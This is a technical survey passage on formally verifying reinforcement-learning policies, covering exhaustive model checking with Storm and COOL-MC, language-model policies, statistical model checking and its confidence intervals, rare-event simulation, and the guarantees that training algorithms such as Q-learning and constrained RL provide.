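With sampling, the chain had as many states as the full MDP in all three tasks. This is expected because networks usually produce their probabilities with softmax, which never outputs exactly zero, so every action stays possible and every state reachable. Gross and Spieker expect the full MDP to exhaust memory sooner. It does have more transitions, but the sampled chains had only 29% to 42% fewer. They also took far longer to build. Storm processed the full Crazy Climber MDP in under half a second, while querying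 the network and building the sampled chain took 22 minutes.

Crazy Climber shows why the check has to use the version of the policy that the robot will run. The greedy player, which always takes its top action, has a collision probability of zero, so none of the 8,192 states it reaches is a collision. The sampling player reaches five times as many states, including collisions. The proof for the greedy player is correct but doesn't apply to the sampling player, so an engineer can rely on it only if the robot also runs greedily, with the same rule for ties.

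The property has no time limit, so the result of 1.0 does not show how soon the sampling player collides. A player that makes a fatal move once in a million steps gets the same result as one that collides within ten steps. Adding a step limit to the property would distinguish these players.

The size of a chain can indicate how a policy behaves. Avoidance has 15,625 states, or 25³, which fits an agent and two obstacles on a 5-by-5 grid. The greedy chain has only 625, or 25², which is the number of ways to place the two obstacles alone. So the greedy agent probably never leaves its cell, which a reward curve would not have shown.

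### Bad policy or impossible requirement?

Suppose the Frozen Lake agent has to reach the frisbee in 95% of runs. The trained network falls into the water in 18% of runs and reaches the frisbee in about 82%. The model checker Storm can use the full MDP to compute the highest success probability any policy can achieve, which Gross reports as 0.822 in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026). The network is already about as good as a policy can be, so more training would barely help, and no policy can meet the 95% requirement in this environment.

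The equations for this grid are small enough to solve by hand. If the intended move and the two slips each have probability exactly one third, the optimal value is 14/17, or about 0.824. The published description rounds the chance of the intended move to 0.33, and splitting the rest between the two slips gives 0.822. Even for a grid this small, the proof applies only to the probabilities written in the model file.

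In Freeway, where training missed a perfect policy, it makes sense to keep training.

The optimal value used to judge a trained policy must be for a property that describes the whole task. The lowest possible probability of falling into the water is 0, not 0.18, because an agent that always chooses "up" can only slide along the top row, which has no holes. That agent also never reaches the frisbee. An engineer who compared the trained network with this minimum would reject even the best policy for reaching the frisbee.

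COOL-MC can also compute a best and a worst case for a smaller set of policies. Suppose the taxi's fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10. At each of these levels, the tool then allows every action that the network would choose at any of the three. Some choices remain open, so the result is a small MDP rather than a Markov chain. Its lowest and highest probabilities bound how the taxi can perform with the poor gauge.

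If Storm can compute the optimal value, it can also output a policy that attains it. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) includes that step in its tutorial. Reinforcement learning is therefore unnecessary on a model this small. In practice, checking a trained policy is useful for tasks like the 10-by-10 collision grid, where the full MDP is too large for the machine but the Markov chain induced by the policy still fits.

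### Policies from language models

Since only the chosen actions matter, the policy can be a language model. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) extended COOL-MC with code that turns each state into a written prompt describing the task and current position, and code that extracts an action from the model's reply. They made the policy deterministic by fixing the random seeds so that the same prompt always got the same answer. The proof therefore applies to the language model together with its prompt and the code that reads its replies, and rewording the prompt creates a new policy that the proof does not cover.

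Five small open models, with up to 7 billion parameters, were compared with networks trained by reinforcement learning. On Frozen Lake, four of the five fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for the trained network. These four are bad policies, since the best possible policy reaches the goal with probability 0.822.

The fifth, Mistral 7B, had a probability of 0 of falling into a hole. Its chain had only four states and ten transitions. On this map, the only policy whose chain has four states and no hole is the one that answers "up" in every cell of the top row, and that chain has exactly ten transitions. The safest language model in the comparison could therefore never reach the frisbee.

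The taxi results have a similar weakness. Three of the five models ran out of fuel with certainty, and two never did. But the prompt gave only the taxi's position, its fuel and the location of the gas station, and asked the model to avoid running out. The two models that never ran out produced chains of only 6 and 11 states, compared with 252 for the trained network, so their results are not evidence that they can deliver a passenger.

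The other limit was time. One small reasoning model took over four hours on the 17 states of Frozen Lake, about 15 minutes per state, and did not finish a stock-trading task within the five-hour cutoff.

Gross avoided this by having the language model write a policy instead of acting as one. The model receives the task's source code and the required property, and outputs all the weights of a small neural network without any training. An optional second step gives it the states where the network's action differs from the optimal one. Finally, Storm checks the network. If the property fails, the language model receives the computed probability and some sample states and tries again. The finished network is fixed, so the check is repeatable even if the language model would produce a different network next time.

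Two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, each made three attempts at three tasks. In all 18 runs, the first network came within 10⁻⁴ of the optimal probability, a margin Gross allows for Storm's numerical error. If Storm used plain value iteration, that margin is reasonable but unproven. The tasks had at most 14,551 states and the networks at most two layers of 32 neurons. The models also had the full source code, including the probabilities, which a reinforcement learning algorithm does not get. Gross adds that they may have seen these public benchmarks during training.

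Six of the networks drove a taxi that had to complete two jobs, and all six completed both with probability 1. Gross then checked the same networks with a third job added. Four of them completed it with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The first proof did not cover the third job, which begins in states beyond the end of the two-job task.

Another experiment added the safety rule that, until both jobs are done, the taxi must never carry a passenger with fewer than 4 units of fuel. In one run, the first network obeyed the rule with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. The correction step raised this share to 98.4%, but the probability of obeying the rule fell to 0. Accuracy was a poor guide to safety here because most of the states counted never occur on the taxi's route, and one wrong action on the route can make the taxi break the rule every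 time. One round of feedback from Storm repaired the network.

### When the model is too large

State explosion limits exhaustive model checking in practice. Brázdil and colleagues put the limit for value iteration at a few million states, because of both time and memory. In the 2022 experiments, COOL-MC took 52 minutes to build the chain for the 10-by-10 collision grid, and Storm solved it in under four minutes. For the 12-by-12 grid, where the three objects can be placed in 2,985,984 ways, COOL-MC built the chain in 110 minutes, but Storm could not solve it.

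Checking only the chain induced by the policy is one way to postpone that limit. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses this method on a model small enough for Storm to analyse whole, and recommends it for larger models. How much it saves depends on the policy, as the taxi and collision grid examples showed.

Storing states more compactly also helps. In Avoidance, a state consists of six coordinates between 0 and 4, which fit into 18 bits. A tool that reserves 16 bytes for every variable needs 96 bytes for the same state. Symbolic storage goes further by replacing the list of individual states with decision diagrams, which are graphs that store repeated patterns only once. If "move east" works the same way in every row of a grid, the diagram can describe it once for all rows.

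*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024), the report on the 2023 competition of verification tools, tests how fast different programs build a complete list of states. Storm's ordinary version succeeded on 202 of 204 benchmarks. Its version based on decision diagrams succeeded on 195, ran out of memory on four, and helped only with some large models. The test required each program to convert its result into an explicit list, so it does not measure how well decision diagrams perform when the whole analysis stays symbolic. Using several processor cores helped more, speeding up one tool by an average factor of 9.1.

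Decision diagrams may help less with trained policies, because they need regular patterns and a network's choices may be irregular even on a very regular grid. COOL-MC also has to query the network state by state, however the model is stored.

Partial exploration avoids some of those queries. Brázdil and colleagues' algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound for each state, initially 0 and 1. It simulates a run, adds any new states it reaches and updates the bounds along the path. It stops when the bounds at the initial state are close enough, even if much of the model is unexplored.

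Suppose that, in the part of the state space explored so far, a policy crashes in 0.4% of runs, finishes safely in 99.5% and enters unexplored states in the remaining 0.1%. The crash probability is then between 0.4%, if none of those last runs crash, and 0.5%, if they all do. This proves that the policy meets a limit of 1% without exploring the remaining states. The algorithm uses simulated runs to choose which states to explore, but it computes the bounds from the known transition probabilities. The bounds are therefore not statistical, though they are valid only if those probabilities are correct.

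Building only some of the states works well when most runs stay in a small part of the model. Brázdil and colleagues report speed-ups of several orders of magnitude for methods that update some states more often than others, and for some models the algorithm builds only a small fraction of the states. This should help little on the collision grid, where the obstacles move everywhere and no region is visited rarely enough to ignore. With a language model that takes 15 minutes per state, each state left out would save 15 minutes. COOL-MC's published experiments build the complete reachable chain, so nobody has measured how much time COOL-MC would save by leaving states out.

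When the full MDP cannot be solved, the optimal value is unknown. On the 10-by-10 grid, the trained policy lasts about 471 steps on average before it collides. Storm could not solve the full MDP, so it is unclear whether the best policy would last 500 steps or 5,000. For reachability probabilities, partial exploration can reduce this uncertainty, because its bounds also apply to the best policy in an MDP. If the upper bound on the best success probability is below the requirement, no amount of training will produce a policy that meets it.

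## What can simulated runs prove?

On the 12-by-12 collision grid, COOL-MC could build the Markov chain of the trained policy, but Storm could not solve it. Simulating the same policy is easy because the program only has to store the current state. It starts in the initial state, queries the network for an action, samples the next state from the model's probabilities, and continues until the run ends. Statistical model checking repeats this many times, records a yes-or-no outcome for each run, such as whether the rover crashed, and turns the count into a statement about the probability of that outcome, with a known confidence level.

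The statistics assume that the runs are independent, so each run needs fresh random numbers and nothing may carry over from one run to the next. The policy must also stay fixed and choose actions as it will on the robot, either greedily or by sampling. Every run then crashes with the same unknown probability $p$, and the number of crashes follows a binomial distribution.

### An interval around the estimate

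The natural estimate $\hat p$ is the number of crashes divided by the number of runs $k$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that this estimate is wrong by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$\Pr(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $k = \ln 40 / (2\varepsilon^2)$. Estimating $p$ to within 0.01 at 95% confidence therefore takes 18,445 runs, and halving the error takes four times as many. The bound holds for every $p$, and an engineer can calculate $k$ before the first run. But it doesn't account for the count varying much less when crashes are rare.

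The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the crash probability at which the observed number of crashes or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the probability at which that number or more would occur 2.5% of the time. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) recommend this interval in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*. They calculate that it needs at most 9,701 runs for an error of 0.01, about half as many as Hoeffding's inequality requires.

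For rare crashes, the difference is much larger. Suppose the rover takes the long route 18,445 times and crashes 102 times, which is close to the expected number. Hoeffding's interval runs from 0 to 1.55%, so it doesn't settle whether the rover meets its 1% limit. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the same runs is 0.45% to 0.67%, which is entirely below the limit.

The usual textbook interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/k}$, is simpler but relies on a large-sample approximation. After 100 runs without a crash, it contains only the value 0. On the short route, the rover crashes with probability 2.17%, so about 11% of 100-run samples contain no crashes. For this route, the "95%" interval therefore contains the true crash probability at most 89% of the time.

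Budde and colleagues reject several refinements because they reach the stated confidence only on average over all values of $p$. The best of these is the Wilson interval with continuity correction, which *What Are the Odds?* (2024) found to perform almost identically to Clopper-Pearson when estimating a model's transition probabilities from data. However, Wilson's coverage can fall short at high confidence levels when $p$ is close to 0 or 1, which is where safety requirements usually lie.

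### Runs without a crash

A safety requirement needs only an upper limit on the crash probability. If a policy crashes in at least 1% of runs, it completes $k$ runs without a crash with probability at most $0.99^k$, which drops below 5% at $k = 299$. So 299 crash-free runs support the claim that the crash probability is below 1%, at 95% confidence. Supporting a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 runs. For small limits, the number of crash-free runs needed is about 3 divided by the limit. The short route has an 11% chance of completing 100 runs without a crash, but only a 0.14% chance of completing 299.

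This test also fails many good policies. The long route meets the limit with a crash probability of 0.56%, but 299 runs on it include at least one crash 81% of the time. An engineer can instead plan 473 runs, which support the same claim if at most one ends in a crash.

The engineer has to choose the plan in advance. Suppose the engineer accepts a policy if it has no crashes in 299 runs, but after exactly one crash continues to 473 runs and accepts it if there are no more. This procedure would accept a policy with a crash probability of exactly 1% about 7.6% of the time, not 5%.

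### Stopping early

Many tools have a similar flaw. They compute an interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. Intervals tend to be narrower when the estimate is close to 0 or 1, so these tools are more likely to stop when chance has pushed the estimate towards either end. Budde and colleagues found a sound default method for probabilities in only two of ten tools that let the user specify the error in advance. One sound alternative is to use part of the permitted 5% for a rough interval for $p$, and then calculate how many more runs are needed for the worst case in that interval.

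The sequential probability ratio test allows a decision after any run. It does not estimate $p$ but decides whether $p$ is above or below a limit. The engineer first chooses an indifference region around the limit, for example 0.7% to 1.3% for a limit of 1%. After $n$ runs with $f$ crashes, the test computes

$$L = f \ln\frac{0.013}{0.007} + (n-f)\ln\frac{0.987}{0.993}.$$

Each crash adds 0.619 to $L$, and each run without a crash subtracts 0.00606. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, the test rejects the policy when $L$ reaches 2.94 and accepts it at −2.94. A policy that never crashes passes after 486 runs, and each crash delays acceptance by about 103 runs. On average, the test accepts the long route after about 1,100 runs and rejects the short route after about 400. A Hoeffding interval narrow enough to separate 0.56% from 1% would need about 93,000 runs.

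The 5% risk applies only outside the indifference region. A policy with a crash probability of 1.1% exceeds the 1% limit, but this test would accept it more than one time in five. If the limit is strict, the engineer can put the whole region below it, for example from 0.7% to 1%.

### The best of twenty policies

Training often produces many candidate policies, and engineers naturally report the best one. Suppose that twenty policies all have a crash probability of exactly 1%, and each passes its test if it completes 299 runs without a crash. Each policy passes with probability just under 5%, but the probability that at least one passes is about 64%. Reporting only a policy that passed and its 299 clean runs would be misleading.

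The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of policies. Each policy then has to pass at an error of 0.25% instead of 5%, which takes 597 runs without a crash instead of 299. If each policy has its own runs, the Šidák correction requires only 594. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses the Bonferroni correction because it is easier to work with and the difference is small.

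Testing all twenty policies this way takes 11,940 runs. Choosing the most promising policy from a few runs of each, then testing only that policy with 299 new runs, requires fewer. The earlier runs cannot count towards the 299, because the selection favoured policies that did well in them by chance. If the chosen policy fails, testing the runner-up also requires a correction because it is a second attempt.

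The same problem occurs when an engineer tests one policy from many starting positions. If each of 600 starting cells has its own 95% confidence interval, up to 30 of the intervals can be wrong on average.

### Deep statistical model checking on Racetrack

Deep statistical model checking (DSMC) began with a 2020 paper on Racetrack, the slippery driving game. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) extended it with larger experiments. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and received 15 numbers describing the car's position, speed and surroundings. In training, the car received a reward of 100 for finishing and a penalty of 20 to 50 for crashing. Larger penalties taught it to stand still or drive in circles and smaller ones taught it to crash quickly, so the penalty reflected what made training work rather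 than how bad a crash would be.

Gros and colleagues checked a network by connecting it to modes, a statistical model checker that reads models in the JANI format. If the network picks an unavailable action, the run enters a "stalled" state, whereas COOL-MC would substitute another action. The experiments used an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, a limit of 10,000 steps per run, and a 20% chance that an acceleration would fail. Gros and colleagues repeated the analysis from every cell of the track, with the car starting at rest.

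On the smallest of three tracks, the crash probability was mostly below 10%, but on the other two it was above 50% from large parts of the track. Gros and colleagues also tested a network in harsher conditions than it had trained for, with half of all accelerations failing. Exhaustive model checking gave the best possible success probabilities under these conditions. The network matched them only near the finish, so most of the failures were due to the network and not just the harsher conditions.

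The formulas for the number of runs do not include the number of states. Each run gives one yes-or-no answer, whether the model has 17 states or 150 million, and the precision depends only on the number of answers and the share that are "yes". Gros and colleagues tested this by dividing each cell of a track into as many as 25 smaller ones. The largest MDP had almost 150 million states, but the number of runs per starting cell barely grew. Computing time per starting cell grew in proportion to the map size, because a car on a finer grid needs more steps to reach the finish.

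The quality of the policy affected the number of runs needed much more. Poorly trained networks almost always crashed and well-trained ones almost always finished, so both were quick to analyse. Networks that crashed about half the time needed the most runs. This fits the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, which is $p(1-p)$, or 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$.

It also shows that the experiments used an adaptive stopping rule, since Hoeffding's inequality would have required 18,445 runs from every cell. Budde and colleagues list an adaptive method by Chen as the earlier default in modes. They found its coverage good in practice, but there is no complete proof that it is sound. If the Racetrack experiments used that default, their 95% confidence is plausible but not proven.

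### Rare failures

The number of runs does depend on how rare the failure is. Gros and colleagues measured 1 to 4 milliseconds for each network query. The table assumes 1 millisecond per query, runs of 100 steps and a single processor core:

| Claim at 95% confidence | Runs without a failure | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| below 1% | 299 | 30 seconds |
| below 0.1% | 2,995 | 5 minutes |
| below one in a million | about 3 million | 3.5 days |
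| below one in a billion | about 3 billion | 9.5 years |

The runs are independent, so spreading them over many cores shortens the time, but making the claim ten times stronger still requires ten times as much computation.

Importance splitting reduces the amount of simulation needed by concentrating it on dangerous situations. It divides the path to a failure into levels, such as smaller and smaller safety margins. Suppose a rover must pass through five levels of danger before it can crash, and each of the six steps from the start to the crash has a probability of 0.1. The probability of a crash is then one in a million. The program starts 10,000 runs and saves the state of each one that reaches level one, about 1,000 in all. It then starts 10,000 new runs from these saved states, saves the states of those that reach level two, and continues in this way up to the crash. To estimate the crash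 probability, it multiplies the fractions of runs that completed each of the six steps.

This takes 60,000 short runs. If all saved states at a level are equally dangerous, the standard error is about 7% of the true value. Ordinary simulation would need about 185 million runs for the same precision.

The result depends on a good measure of danger. In Racetrack, the distance left over after full braking would work better than the distance to the wall, which ignores the car's speed. With a poor measure, most repetitions of the procedure give estimates that are too low, and a few give estimates that are far too high. Splitting also doesn't help if the failure has no warning stages, as when a motor fails in a single step with a probability of one in a million.

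The simulator must be able to save its state, including any memory the policy has, and restart from it. Runs that start from the same saved state share a history, so they are not independent and the Clopper-Pearson interval does not apply. Budde and colleagues leave sound intervals for rare-event simulation to future work.

### Simulators without a formal model

DSMC needs a formal model of the task. MoGym, a 2022 toolbox from the same group, turns JANI models into training environments and then uses modes to check the trained policy. But most reinforcement learning benchmarks exist only as program code, usually with the standard Gymnasium interface. Its main functions, "reset" and "step", correspond to the minimal simulator that Alur and colleagues assume.

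*PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that works with any simulator that has this interface. The user defines a property of a run, such as "reaches the goal", and specifies either the error or the number of runs. PyDSMC then chooses a statistical method. By default it uses the textbook intervals, which need about half as many runs as Clopper-Pearson but do not guarantee the stated confidence. The user has to request a sound method.

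The default interval differs visibly from the Clopper-Pearson interval in one of the tool's eight test environments, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to run as fast as possible. The robot ended 18 of 2,000 runs (0.9%) with a negative total reward. The default interval was 0.49% to 1.31%, while the Clopper-Pearson interval would be about 0.53% to 1.42%. The default therefore understates the upper limit, which is the limit that matters most for safety.

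Gros and colleagues also compared such evaluations with the reward curves that researchers usually report. The average reward during training was mostly outside the confidence interval from separate evaluation runs, partly because the robot tries random actions while it learns. The policy at the peak of the training curve was clearly worse than the best one available. They recommend checking policies regularly during training and keeping the best, but this again selects one policy from many, so its final figure needs to come from fresh runs.

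Without a formal model, nobody can compute the exact crash probability or the optimal value for comparison. The guarantee applies to the simulator's code, including any bugs in it.

### Runs that reach the step limit

A simulation has to end, but "the rover never crashes" covers unlimited time. A run gives a clear answer if the rover reaches the goal or crashes, but a rover that drives in circles may never do either. A program can look for such loops by storing the states it has visited, but this loses the low memory use that makes simulation attractive. Most tools therefore stop each run after a fixed number of steps.

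The result can depend on how the engineer counts unfinished runs. Suppose that out of 1,000 runs, 993 reach the goal, 2 crash and 5 reach the step limit. If the unfinished runs count as safe, the upper bound on the crash probability is 0.63% at 95% confidence. If they count as crashes, the bound is 1.31%, which is too high if the maximum allowed is 1%. Counting them as safe is correct for the property "crashes within the step limit". For a claim about unlimited time, the engineer has to count them as crashes, unless there is a separate argument that they would never have crashed.

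Gros and colleagues do not explain how their Racetrack analysis counts runs that reach 10,000 steps. On a Racetrack variant with random tracks, PyDSMC measured an 84% probability of reaching the goal and an 8% probability of hitting a wall. The remaining 8% of runs probably reached the limit of 100 steps. If all of these runs would eventually have hit a wall, the probability of hitting one without a step limit would be about 16%.

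A policy can also look safe because it leaves runs unfinished. In another PyDSMC test, a robot had to cross a grid with three moving obstacles. It almost never collided, but it reached the goal in only 49% of runs. Gros and colleagues concluded from the average run length that the robot often stood still until time ran out.

### Average costs and rewards

Some requirements concern an average, such as energy use or the number of steps. Hoeffding's inequality also works for averages if every run's total lies between known limits $a$ and $b$, but the number of runs needed grows with $(b-a)^2$. Estimating the average length of a run to within one step takes 18,445 runs if no run can exceed 100 steps, and about 1.84 million if the limit is 1,000.

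For a fixed number of runs, Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which uses the whole distribution of the results instead of only their average. On 44 benchmark problems, its intervals were narrower than Hoeffding's by an average factor of 1.72.

A sound interval for the average total reward requires correct limits on that reward. For the game with random tracks, *PyDSMC* gives the maximum total reward as 150 but reports an average of 208.79. The description of the rewards suggests a maximum of 250, with 100 for all the intermediate goals together and 150 for the finish. If the tool was given 150 as the upper limit, its nominally sound interval for that average has no guarantee.

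Without an upper limit on the cost of a run, no number of runs is enough in general to guarantee an accurate estimate of the average. Suppose one trip in 1,000 causes a repair bill of 1,000 and all others cost nothing, so that the average cost is 1. An engineer who simulates 500 trips sees no repair 61% of the time and would then report an average of 0. Budde and colleagues tested the textbook confidence interval on a chain of this type with 500 runs. The interval should have contained the true average 95% of the time, but it did so only about 39% of the time.

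Many ordinary tasks have no upper limit on the number of attempts. If each attempt to dock succeeds with probability 0.5, the average is 2 attempts, but any number is possible. Budde and colleagues prove that bounds on the number of states, the smallest transition probability and the largest reward per state are in principle enough to compute a sound interval. But this requires an impractical step limit, over 500 million steps for a chain with only five states and a smallest transition probability of 0.05.

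A sound lower limit is much easier to obtain, because any large values the simulation missed would only raise the true average. Budde and colleagues replace a small fraction of the highest results with 0 and then take the average. With 10,000 runs at 95% confidence, the fraction is 1.36%, or about 136 runs. On their benchmarks, ten times as many runs shrank the gap between the limit and the true average by a factor of about 2.6.

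A lower limit on energy use is of little help, since the engineer needs to know that the battery is large enough. A lower limit is what the engineer needs for the average time until a crash. Stopping long runs early does not invalidate this limit, because counting only the completed steps underestimates the time.

### Policies drawn at random

A statistical model checker needs a policy to simulate. If the user gives it an MDP without one, many tools choose every action uniformly at random. Gros and colleagues note that on Racetrack this random policy reaches the finish less than 10% of the time, unless the car starts right beside it. That figure measures the random policy, so it gives very little information about the task.

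Lightweight strategy sampling instead tries many policies, each identified by a random 32-bit number. In a state with $m$ available actions, the program uses a hash function to scramble this number and a description of the state into a new number. The remainder after dividing the new number by $m$ selects the action. The same policy number always gives the same action in the same state, so the program can simulate a memoryless policy without storing a table of its choices.

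The crash probability of the best policy found is an upper bound on the lowest achievable crash probability, but it gives no lower bound. If it is below 1% after the correction for multiple policies, the task has a safe policy. A safe policy may still exist even if all the sampled ones crash often. Suppose a safe trip requires the right choice between two actions in each of 20 states. A random policy gets all 20 right about once in a million draws, so 10,000 draws have only a 1% chance of including a safe policy.

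D'Argenio and colleagues extended the method to several objectives. The rover has two, safety and speed, and its long route is safer but slower than its short one. The rover can achieve any mixture of the two results by choosing a route at random at the start of each trip. These best possible compromises form the Pareto front.

Their method estimates all the objectives for each sampled policy and draws a confidence box around those estimates. Connecting the most pessimistic corners of the boxes gives a set of compromises that are achievable with the stated confidence. To make good use of a limited number of runs, the method discards unpromising policies early and then evaluates the remaining ones with fresh runs.

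D'Argenio and colleagues tested this on 40 benchmark problems, with fewer than 10,000 policies in each experiment. On a problem with about 2.7 billion states, the method took 3 to 11 seconds, while exhaustive model checking did not finish within an hour. The result was close to the true front on some problems, but on a Mars rover model with about 151,000 states, the worst point was off by a factor of 2.2 to 3.6. On a version with 1.38 million states, it was off by a factor of 15 to 44, while exhaustive model checking solved that version exactly in 1.3 minutes.

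## What does reinforcement learning guarantee by itself?

Model checking and simulation examine a policy after training. A guarantee for the training algorithm itself could make that check unnecessary. Several such guarantees exist, but most apply to small MDPs and ensure a high reward rather than safety.

### Convergence and sample bounds

Q-learning is the classic example of an algorithm with a convergence proof. It keeps a table with one number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, an estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. When a step leads from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the algorithm moves the entry towards the new evidence:

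$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr].$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that, with discounted rewards, the table converges to the true values with probability 1 if the algorithm tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink, but slowly enough that learning does not stall (their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite).

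The first condition matters even for the two-route rover. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, a crash adds another −50, and the rover's first attempt at the short route ends in a crash. With an initial step size of 1, the entry for the short route becomes −51, although its true value is about −2.2. A rover that always took the route with the higher entry would probably never try the short one again, so the entry would stay wrong.

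A convergence guarantee does not limit how long learning takes, but a PAC guarantee includes a numerical bound. Under the definition that Alur and colleagues use, with a chosen probability, at most $N$ of the policies that the algorithm outputs fall short of the optimum by more than $\varepsilon$. $N$ depends on the chosen error and probability, the size of the specification, and the numbers of states and actions. Efficient algorithms with such bounds exist for discounted reward and for reward over a fixed number of steps. This definition does not limit when the poor policies appear, so the final policy could be one of them. Yang and colleagues use a definition that is more useful to an engineer, in which $N$ is the number of samples and the policy learned from them is near-optimal with the chosen probability.

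These bounds do not depend on the transition probabilities, because discounting gives distant events almost no weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, everything after the first 459 steps carries less than 1% of the total weight. A transition that is too rare to appear in training therefore usually has little effect on the discounted return.

### Where deep networks break the conditions

A deep network trained on a finite budget meets almost none of the conditions under which Q-learning is guaranteed to converge. It has no separate entry for each state, so an update for one state also changes the values of others, and the estimates can grow without limit. Training visits only some of the states, and few of those often. Engineers usually choose step sizes by trial and error, and training stops when the budget runs out.

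*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example of how shared parameters can make a policy worse. A network treats two states as the same, one common and one rare. A new action gives a reward of 2 in the common state but −20 in the rare one, which occurs in 10% of runs. The old policy almost never tried this action, so the two states had nearly equal values and merging them looked harmless. If training switches the policy to the new action because of the reward of 2, the average return becomes 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2, which is worse than before.

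Their remedy limits how much one update can change the policy. They prove that the return then never drops and converges to the optimum, provided that the sets of states and actions are finite and sampling covers every state. For larger state spaces, their guarantee depends on how accurately a learned model predicts transitions and rewards. The field calls such results "safe policy improvement" because the return does not fall, but the robot can still crash.

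### Optimal but unsafe

With a discount factor of 0.98, perfect training already picked the rover's unsafe route. A crash penalty that is too low has the same effect without any discounting. Suppose that each step costs the rover 1 and a crash costs an additional $C$. From their average lengths and crash probabilities, the short and the long route have expected costs of

$$1.087 + 0.02174\,C \quad\text{and}\quad 2.222 + 0.00556\,C,$$

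which are equal when $C$ is about 70.

| Crash penalty | Cost of short route | Cost of long route | Optimal policy | Meets the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.17 | 2.50 | short route | no |
| 100 | 3.26 | 2.78 | long route | yes |

The reward does not include the 1% limit, and at a penalty of 50, perfect learning produces the policy that breaks it. The learning curve would look equally good whether or not the optimal policy met the limit, because it levels off at the optimum either way.

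A very large penalty would work for this rover. On Racetrack, however, the car learned to stand still or drive in circles when the penalties were large.

### Limits on average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning separates the two concerns. Each transition has a cost as well as a reward, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return whose expected cost stays within a budget $d$. The usual method maximises

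$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d),$$

where $R$ and $C$ are a run's total reward and cost. It raises the weight $\lambda$ when the policy exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise. If a crash costs 1 and everything else costs 0, $\lambda$ is simply the crash penalty, so the algorithm searches for the right penalty and the designer does not have to guess it.

The fastest rover policy within the 1% limit chooses the short route with probability 27% at each step from the start. It takes 1.91 steps on average and crashes with probability exactly 1%, which leaves no margin for error. Any trip that takes only the short route still has a 2.17% risk. If the algorithm can choose only one route at a time, $\lambda$ hovers around 70 and the policy switches between the two routes. Crashes can then average 1% over training, but the policy may be taking the short route when training stops.

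The average number of crashes per run equals the probability of a crash, because each run has at most one. The average of a quantity that adds up during a run doesn't give a probability in this way. Suppose a robot may be too close to a person for an average of at most one second per run. It meets this limit if it is never too close in 99 runs and is too close for 100 seconds in the hundredth. The limit only implies that at most one run in ten reaches 10 seconds, and at most one in a hundred reaches 100.

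*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) instead constrains the probability that a run has no violation, and requires a stated confidence in the result. The method starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of this probability as equally plausible, and updates it after each simulated run. Training puts more weight on safety while the confidence is low and more on reward once it is high. After 298 runs without a violation, the confidence that at least 99% of runs are safe reaches 95%; the classical calculation requires 299 runs.

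But the published test has a flaw at such strict limits. It rejects a policy once the confidence that the policy is unsafe reaches 95%, and under the uniform prior, that confidence is already 99% before the first run. Even a policy that never crashes would therefore fail after one run. An engineer would need a different prior or a minimum number of runs.

None of this makes training itself safe. Belzner and Wirsing state that the general scheme ensures safety only once it has converged. If the rover drives each of its routes 1,000 times during training, it crashes about 27 times. The convergence condition for Q-learning makes this worse because it requires the algorithm to keep trying dangerous actions. Crashes in a simulator do no harm, but preventing them on a real robot requires an additional safeguard, such as a shield that blocks unsafe actions.

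### Turning temporal logic into rewards

A reward for each step cannot directly express a requirement about the whole run, such as the office robot's requirement to visit two offices again and again. In the corridor, the right direction depends on which office comes next, and the robot's position does not contain that information.

An automaton can supply the missing memory. Manganaris and colleagues give one with three states for this requirement. It moves to its next state when the robot visits the first office and again when the robot visits the second, then returns to its initial state. The robot meets the requirement if the automaton returns to that state infinitely often.

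The learning program runs the automaton alongside the simulator and treats each pair of robot state and automaton state as one state. With a three-state automaton, a building with 100 cells has up to 300 such states. The program gives a reward for each completed round and applies ordinary reinforcement learning. It does not need the transition probabilities, because it updates the automaton after each simulated step. The learned policy is memoryless on the pairs, so the robot has to remember only the current automaton state.

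The automaton can become very large for long formulas. Constructing it can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as Wang, Roohi and colleagues (2020) note in *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning*.

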